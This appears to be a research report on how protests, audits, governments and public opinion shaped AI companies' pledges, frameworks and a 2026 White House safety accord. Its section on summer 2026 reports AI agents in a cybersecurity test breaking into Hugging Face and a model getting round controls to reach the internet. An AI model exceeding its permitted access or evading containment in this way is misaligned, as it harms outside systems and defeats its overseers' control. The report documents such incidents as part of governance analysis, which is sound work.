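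Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks since 2018. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They therefore argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the four exclusions with a promise to weigh benefits against risks case by case and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

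National security explains the deletion better than the argument about general-purpose technology does, because a ban on weapons makes it harder to sell to armed forces. The general-purpose argument has some merit. In 2018 Google could decline to build a tool for drone footage, but a chatbot can summarise a supply report or a list of targets, so any limit has to apply to what the customer does with it. However, a company can write such limits into its contracts. Under the 2018 principles, managers were also already supposed to consider whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one.

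Human rights groups condemned Google for dropping its pledge not to use AI to develop weapons or surveillance technologies, but Google did not restore it. In Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent", and Amnesty urged governments not to let "the facade of self-regulation" distract them from making binding law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called Google's new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) reported a Google worker's statement that many colleagues still felt the company shouldn't be in the "business of war".

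The following year, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks, although about 600 employees had signed a letter against it. Fortune (2026) compared this with the 2018 Maven revolt and found that management was now refusing to back down. The contract lets the government use the models for any lawful purpose but includes a statement that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to 凤凰网科技, which republished a Chinese account of a BBC report. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses.

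Others left too. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported research engineer Sofia Liguori's resignation in October. Alex Turner, who tried to stop the deal from inside, says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed."

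Google again faced a staff protest over work for the Pentagon, but this time it didn't give way. Far fewer people signed, although they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Refusing would also now have left the work to Google's competitors, since the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks on 1 May, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had shown that refusing could have other consequences too.

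A pledge made under pressure can still last. Google left its pledge in place for more than six years after the Maven protest, which is hard to explain if its managers were only waiting for the anger to pass. They may have changed their minds about military work as rivalry with China grew, or decided that the pledge had become too expensive. Either way, they could remove it by editing a web page, without the consent of the staff who had protested.

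### The Gender Shades audit

Researchers can put pressure on a company by testing its product and publishing the results, as Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did in *Gender Shades*. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. All three companies sold it as an online service, so the researchers could submit photographs as any paying developer would. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not entirely external to Microsoft.

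Existing collections of test photographs mostly showed lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well overall while failing on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin, judged on a scale dermatologists use. The companies' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

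The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. *Gender Shades* therefore includes separate results for South Africa, whose portraits were similar in quality to the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there with men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

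The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. In August, a second team repeated the test on new versions of the same products, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, give the results. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

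| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

This comes close to an experiment, with the named companies as the treated group and the others as the control. Its most obvious weakness is that it has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't say how much they improved.

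We can still put a limit on how much Amazon and Kairos improved. To have improved by as much as IBM, which improved least of the three named companies, Amazon's software would have had to start with an error rate of 49.1%, about the same as guessing a person's sex by tossing a coin. Few companies would sell such a product, so Amazon almost certainly improved by less than any of the three. The argument is weaker for Kairos, which would have had to start at 40.2% to match IBM.

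That still doesn't prove that the audit caused the difference, because Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the companies at random. They chose large sellers with public demonstrations of their software, and such companies may have been improving faster anyway. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the paper, so its engineers may already have been working on one. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. The audit may also have influenced the control group, which included Kairos, whose founder responded publicly to the first audit. That would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

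Other evidence also suggests that the audit prompted the updates. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced them. The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group in which the audit had found the most errors. This is weaker evidence, because the software already made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men and so had little room to improve for them.

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, because each would worry about falling behind the others. By contrast, Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020 explicitly avoided comparing Facebook with other companies. Facebook cooperated with the auditor, Laura Murphy, and the audit covered its main app in areas from elections to algorithmic bias. Civil society groups responded mostly negatively to the audit, according to *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues,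 2021).

The companies fixed the errors the researchers had measured, which were in guessing a person's sex. Police want to know whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task and a more dangerous use of the technology. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

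The measured improvement also depended on who ran the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. To reduce bias, IBM also compiled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, but this created a privacy problem because the people pictured had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

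### Facial recognition for the police

Amazon shareholders cited the audit in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Amazon had been confident about the technology. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's software, the company answered that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people could abuse it.

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, three companies announced limits within days of each other.

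| Company | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Left the market for general-purpose facial recognition | Took on a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Stopped police use for a year | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Promised not to sell to US police until a national law governed the technology | Congress passed no such law before Amazon's year ran out |

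IBM made the broadest promise, but the term "general-purpose" left room for systems built for one customer. The company said its British contract was consistent with its 2020 promise. Amazon gave up existing business with police and kept its pause after the protests ended, which is better evidence of a lasting change. Microsoft had no police sales to give up, but in 2022 it announced that it would withdraw features that infer a person's gender, age or emotions from a photograph, including the function that Gender Shades had tested.

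The timing suggests that the protests triggered the announcements. The companies had known about the bias for more than two years, and no new study could explain why all three acted in the same week. The audit may still have mattered, because it had made police use of their software a racial justice issue before the protests began. Without it, demonstrators might have focused less on companies that sold cloud computing. Less familiar suppliers, such as Clearview AI, kept selling facial recognition to police, as we would expect if public exposure led the three companies to act.

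The prospect of a law could have had the same effect. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had already restricted the technology, and members of Congress had introduced several bills. Amazon and Microsoft tied their decisions to action by Congress. They may have wanted a national law milder than the city bans, consistent rules across the country, or a respectable way to stop, and the sequence of events fits all three.

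### Councils, coalitions and an ethics team

Pressure can also destroy a form of self-governance. In 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on AI ethics, then cancelled it little more than a week later. Percy and colleagues attribute the cancellation to concerns about some members' military connections and positions on civil rights. Many of the critics would have welcomed outside oversight by other people, but Google abolished the council instead of replacing its members. Critics lost a possible source of scrutiny, though probably not a powerful one, since the council could only advise.

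The Partnership on AI, which included civil society groups as well as companies, lasted longer. After Gender Shades, IBM and Microsoft cited their membership as a source of accountability. But Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in 2020. In its resignation statement, quoted by Green, it said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This was only one member's judgement, though Access Now had seen the Partnership from the inside.

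Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, later became technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had been fired and called the company institutionally racist. Thousands of employees and outside academics protested, but she did not return.

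Gebru had criticised an employer's products before. She was at Microsoft Research when Gender Shades reported the failings of Microsoft's software. At Google, managers objected to her research before it was published. Google could reasonably expect to review research that carried its name, but outsiders then had less reason to rely on its ethics team to reveal bad news about its products.

### Where products and contracts changed

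Companies changed a product or gave up a contract when critics asked for something specific and could check whether the company had done it. Maven was a single contract with an end date, and other researchers could measure Microsoft's error rate again. The AI principles, the Google council and the Partnership all left companies to decide what good conduct required. After Gender Shades, Microsoft set up an ethics committee and IBM published principles, but the new software is much better evidence that the audit had an effect, because researchers tested it.

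The critics who succeeded could also threaten something the company valued. Google needed engineers, and companies selling face-analysis software didn't want customers to think a competitor's product worked better. Access Now could withhold little besides the use of its name.

The outcome also depended on how much the companies stood to lose. Fixing the face-analysis software made it more accurate overall and relieved the companies of criticism. Google lost one contract by letting Maven lapse, but it remained free to seek others. In 2026 its staff made an equally clear demand about a particular military deal, but the protest failed. Refusing that deal would have shut Google out of work that its rivals had accepted, and might have angered the government.

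Public anger and, perhaps, the chance that Congress would act had changed between 2018, when Amazon was defending its sales of facial recognition to police, and 2020, when it stopped them. No federal law governed police use of the technology in either year, so the lack of a law can't by itself explain the timing of these decisions. It did affect what happened afterwards, because no regulator could hold Google to its weapons pledge or reopen its ethics council.

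## Safety pledges by the leading AI developers, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, critics were mostly arguing about AI models that nobody had built yet, whereas Google's staff in 2018 had objected to a contract the company had already signed. Developers responded with conditional promises that set out what they would test for and what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. It is hard to trace these promises to a single cause because campaigners, governments and the companies' own researchers were often asking for similar things in the same months.

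### 2023: a letter, a statement and a White House pledge

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

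No leading developer agreed to pause training as the letter had asked. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, probably in part because it committed them to so little. Its one sentence placed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but didn't require companies to do anything specific. Some of the industry's leaders were now among those pressing it to take the danger seriously.

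On 4 May, the White House called in the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The chiefs of three of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement almost four weeks later, so the statement can't have started the government's work, though it may have helped. On 21 July, four months after the pause letter and seven weeks after the extinction statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their voluntary commitments, which Crowell's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) summarised for the law firm's clients. Officials were also drafting an executive order, which gave the companies a reason to volunteer something first.

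The companies accepted commitments much milder than a pause. They promised outside testing, better protection of unreleased models against theft, and ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Some of this was already existing practice. For example, OpenAI had asked outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it.

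Within days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body to develop good practices and share information with lawmakers and researchers, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. A company that fears losing customers if it alone is careful has reason to want such a body.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft *Preparedness Framework* in December. Each had a capability threshold, a schedule of tests and a required response. Under such a safety framework, a developer continues until its tests find a dangerous ability, and then adds protections or stops. The signatories of the pause letter had instead wanted developers to stop at the power of GPT-4.

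| Part | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or shows early signs of acting autonomously | The model scores low, medium, high or critical on cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Test | After every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | After every doubling of effective computing power |
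| Required response | Stronger protection against theft and misuse, with a pause in training if it isn't ready | Release only at medium or below, and further development only at high or below, once safeguards are in place |

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It can't test that directly, so it recruits volunteers without the relevant expertise. Half of them get the model and half get only a search engine. Everyone writes a plan for a dangerous project, and specialists mark the plans. If the search-engine group gets 20% of the important steps right and the model group gets 50%, the model has multiplied performance by 2.5.

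The next step depends on the danger limit the company chose in advance. If it decided that anything above 2 was dangerous, it has to add protections, such as filters that block questions about pathogens and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model and removing the filters. If it set the limit at 5, it can release the model as it is. (These figures are invented.) In 2023, no outsider had to approve the limit.

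If volunteers succeed with the model, the developer knows it can help them, but their failure is less conclusive because the model may be harmless or they may have asked it the wrong questions. Anthropic's policy partly addressed this by setting its warning levels below the real threshold, so that tests would alert the company before a model reached it.

ARC Evals, a research group later renamed METR, had been developing the idea for these documents with people at the laboratories, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. Neither company was responding to an accident of its own. A framework also suits a company that wants to keep building, because the company can answer a demand to pause now by promising to pause later, under conditions it defines.

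### Seoul, Paris and the turn towards speed

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Google DeepMind had released its own four days before the signing. The British and South Korean governments, which organised the commitments, also obtained signatures from developers in China and the United Arab Emirates, where American and European critics had little influence.

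Much of the political pressure then fell away. Donald Trump won the US election that November and soon rescinded Biden's executive order, and the Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on innovation than safety. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that focused on keeping a competitive edge over China, according to the client briefing *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025).

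AI companies continued to adopt safety frameworks in early 2025. In the ten days before the Paris summit that February, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs and xAI published a draft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with a framework. Google extended its own framework on 4 February, the same day it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, so a general loss of interest in self-governance can't explain the removal.

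A better explanation is how much each pledge required the companies to give up. The ban on weapons closed off paying customers, whereas the companies gave up almost nothing by keeping to a threshold that no model had reached. Meeting the Paris deadline is therefore only weak evidence of the companies' conviction.

A more demanding test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that its framework reserved for more dangerous models. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. The protections included filters that were bound to block some legitimate questions, and no US law required them. This is fairly good evidence that a framework can change what a company does even after political support for AI safety has weakened. But Anthropic's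 customers and staff expect more caution than most, so the evidence may not apply to other developers.

Pressure continued in Europe, where rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so companies that sold there still needed much of the testing and paperwork. The joint pledges fared worse than the companies' own documents. The Paris summit produced no successor to the Seoul commitments on dangerous capabilities, and the new US administration had little interest in asking for one.

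### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to remove limits the company had set for itself. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to seek terms that would allow any lawful use of the AI it bought. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified work and did not object to having military customers, but it refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

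Amodei defended the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. He also said that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. If such surveillance is lawful only because nobody foresaw it, a contract that permits every lawful use gives very little protection against it.

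The government responded within a day. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and the two sides were still in court when it published its prospectus in October.

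Anthropic kept its limits even though doing so hurt its business, which is evidence that it was sincere. The $200 million mattered less than the supply-chain label, which could scare off other companies that work for the military. But Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and employees of rival laboratories signed a letter of support. Anthropic could not have counted on either when it refused, though giving in would also have made a company known for its caution look foolish.

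The refusal limited the Pentagon much less, because by May it had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. One supplier's rule restricts a customer only if other suppliers have the same rule, and the government, which would have had to write a rule for all suppliers, was itself the customer.

### A break-in, a staff letter and two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached outside systems. The 2023 frameworks relied on testing to reveal danger before release, but these incidents showed that testing could itself cause harm.

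On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Google's staff had addressed their letter about Project Maven to their own chief executive. The 2026 signatories may have gone to the government instead because they believed that a company slowing down alone would fall behind its competitors. The letter appeared in the same month as the break-in, but drafting it and collecting signatures would have taken time, so the organisers may have started before they knew of the break-in.

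A week later, on 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and came away with a new voluntary framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Trump had already ordered his officials to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with frontier developers on 2 June, before the break-in, as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reported at the time. The break-in may have sped up the work or changed the framework's contents. OpenAI had also called for federal rules in June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

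OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said it now ran frontier training without live internet access. Both pauses were shorter than the six months demanded in 2023, but they interrupted the company's most valuable work, which no open letter had done.

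A *New York Times* investigation published on 29 September makes the pauses look less creditable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the newspaper's finding that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Also in September, Amodei publicly called for AI companies to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, but Altman, who ran the largest laboratory, had criticised it. Calling for an industry-wide slowdown does not commit a company to slow down alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's call, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police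 Itself*.

Some developers also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased models and internal tools, where the summer's incidents happened and where a tester who receives only the finished product would have missed them.

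### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI developers at the White House. News reports the next day described what looked like two agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* called the document they signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Both articles quote the same sentence, about every company being responsible for developing its own technology safely. They also list the same six company signatories and the same four points. These are almost certainly two names for one document. ("Super intelligence" is simply the Trump administration's name for AI.)

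The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Musk. Some reports list Musk's company as xAI and others as its parent, SpaceX. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also made the White House commitments of July 2023, and Nvidia had joined them that September. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the original seven companies, did not sign this time.

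The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
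2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Most of this text concerns who checks whom. It doesn't describe any ability that would be too dangerous to develop or any point at which a company would have to stop, though a safety framework is supposed to specify both. The Seoul signatories had at least promised to hold back a model in extreme cases. A company could set up all four layers and still build whatever it liked, as long as its controls met its own standards.

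The agreement created no legal duties, although its text allows that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they were so complex, even though six companies promised that same day to let auditors try to do so.

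For two months the promises had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a schedule after its AI task force met the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

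| Task | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which would check whether the company is complying | January 2027 |

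The schedule makes it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out, and none of the five items requires anyone to publish the results. The dates are also in an awkward order, since companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to examine.

### The argument over the accord

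Reactions that day depended partly on what people hoped would follow. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Duball, Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Basu attributes the same phrase to Amodei.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation, published a more considered defence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" and saw it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

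There is a reasonable case for that view. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said advances in AI had already made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete. A private standard is easier to update than a law. Six competitors accepted the same duties on the same dates, so none has to fear that caution will put it at a disadvantage to the others. The accord also improves on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, under which companies originally graded themselves.

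Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, made the opposing case in a Brookings Institution article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. The article shortly predates the accord, so he was arguing against relying on the industry in general rather than against these terms. Wheeler is concerned with how to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest, which none of the accord's four layers addresses. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but the public might have wanted different controls, or no such model at all.

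Other weaknesses arise because the companies control their own oversight. Each company chooses its auditor, can dismiss it and presumably pays it. A board committee can be no more independent than the board itself, and at Meta Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, Deutscher reports, and had not prevented the break-in, in which OpenAI's model got round a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the American broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

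Wheeler's objection is harder to answer because better auditing would not remove it. But Wheeler objects to treating the accord as sufficient, and Londoño does not claim that it is. Whether the accord was worth signing depends on what would have happened without it. Even weak checks are a gain if the alternative was no checks at all, but the accord could leave the public worse off if it makes a binding law less likely. Since Trump already opposed federal legislation, the accord probably did little to reduce the chances of such a law in the short run.

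### Criticism, incidents or more capable models

Public criticism, a company's own accidents, and the growing abilities of the models could each have prompted these measures. OpenAI's second pause is the best evidence for the role of accidents. Every leading developer was facing criticism that September, but this pause followed an event inside OpenAI and covered the company's most capable models. Staff had warned of the danger months earlier, and OpenAI did not act until after the event, which suggests that knowing about the danger was not enough.

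The accord reflects the same accidents. Its signatories promised to stop models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", which the 2023 commitments had no reason to mention. Mascellino connects this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google, Nvidia and Musk's company also signed, although the incidents were not theirs. They may have been worried by what had happened to their competitors, and may also have thought it unwise to refuse a president who had banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies seven months before.

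The leading developers made their commitments and wrote the first frameworks in 2023, when nothing comparable to the Hugging Face break-in had happened, so accidents can't explain those pledges. The remaining explanations are criticism and the models' capabilities, which are very hard to separate because the critics were reacting to the models. The open letter calling for a pause in AI training, for example, appeared eight days after GPT-4 and mentioned it by name.

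Between the Seoul and Paris summits, models kept improving while political pressure in the United States fell, and more companies published safety frameworks. This suggests that the companies were responding to more than criticism and government attention. But they had also promised in Seoul, under pressure, to publish by a fixed date, so the new frameworks don't show that they would have acted without that pressure.

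We can't tell from the record which events of summer 2026 caused the accord. A break-in, a letter from more than 1,100 employees, Amodei's call to slow down and a White House invitation all came within about ten weeks, and each made the others more likely. The break-in, which required a model good enough at hacking to carry it out, gave critics their strongest argument. The *New York Times* investigation is one of the few events we can rule out as a cause, because it was published on the day the companies signed.

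What managers knew, and when, would be better evidence than the order of public events. The newspaper obtained OpenAI emails showing that internal warnings went unheeded. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in. If the case goes ahead, the company may have to hand over records of why it finally stopped training.

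## What opinion surveys and survey experiments show about public pressure

The staff, researchers and officials who confronted AI companies were small groups, and most of them had something to withhold, such as their labour or a contract. Surveys measure the views of the wider public. Since at least 2023, most Americans have told pollsters that they want slower AI development and more regulation. But public opinion does a company no harm until somebody acts on it, and companies did not reliably adopt measures when opinion turned against them.

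### When Americans became worried

The polling organisation Pew has asked the same question since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned than excited":

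| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Almost all of the increase in worry among adults in general came between Pew surveys conducted in mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, and the first week of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In those months, many people tried a chatbot for the first time. They also heard the heads of three leading laboratories warn of human extinction from AI, so the companies themselves may have caused some of the worry.

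The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the non-profit Sentience Institute, also found that Americans were significantly more concerned in 2023 than in 2021, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran the survey again in 2024 and 2025, but that the comparison it published in 2025 covers only the first two rounds.

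The trend in public opinion of AI since 2023 depends on the question asked. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Pew's measure of unease about AI hardly changed over the same years. These results are consistent, because someone can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about it.

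Both series show similar results for young adults. In Gallup's, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so they were turning against AI a year before the country as a whole. This could matter to companies that recruit and sell to people in their twenties, though young people's use of AI doesn't seem to have fallen much.

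American attitudes toward AI aren't shared everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

### What people asked for

In February and March 2026, pollsters asked 1,330 US citizens how much the government had done to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Even among Republicans, whose president opposed regulation, 53% chose "too little". In a second survey that summer, 68% of all respondents did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

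Specific rules were even more popular. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight, found that 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. The question about test results offered only degrees of support and opposition, so people with no view had to choose one or the other. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe. That question let them decline to choose, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

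*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. Because the proposed pause covered both, a person who mainly wanted to stop a data centre near home could have supported it.

Support for a pause was not new. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 69% supported a six-month pause in 2023. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% favoured pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations existed. The three questions differ too much to show a trend, but a clear majority supported a pause in each case.

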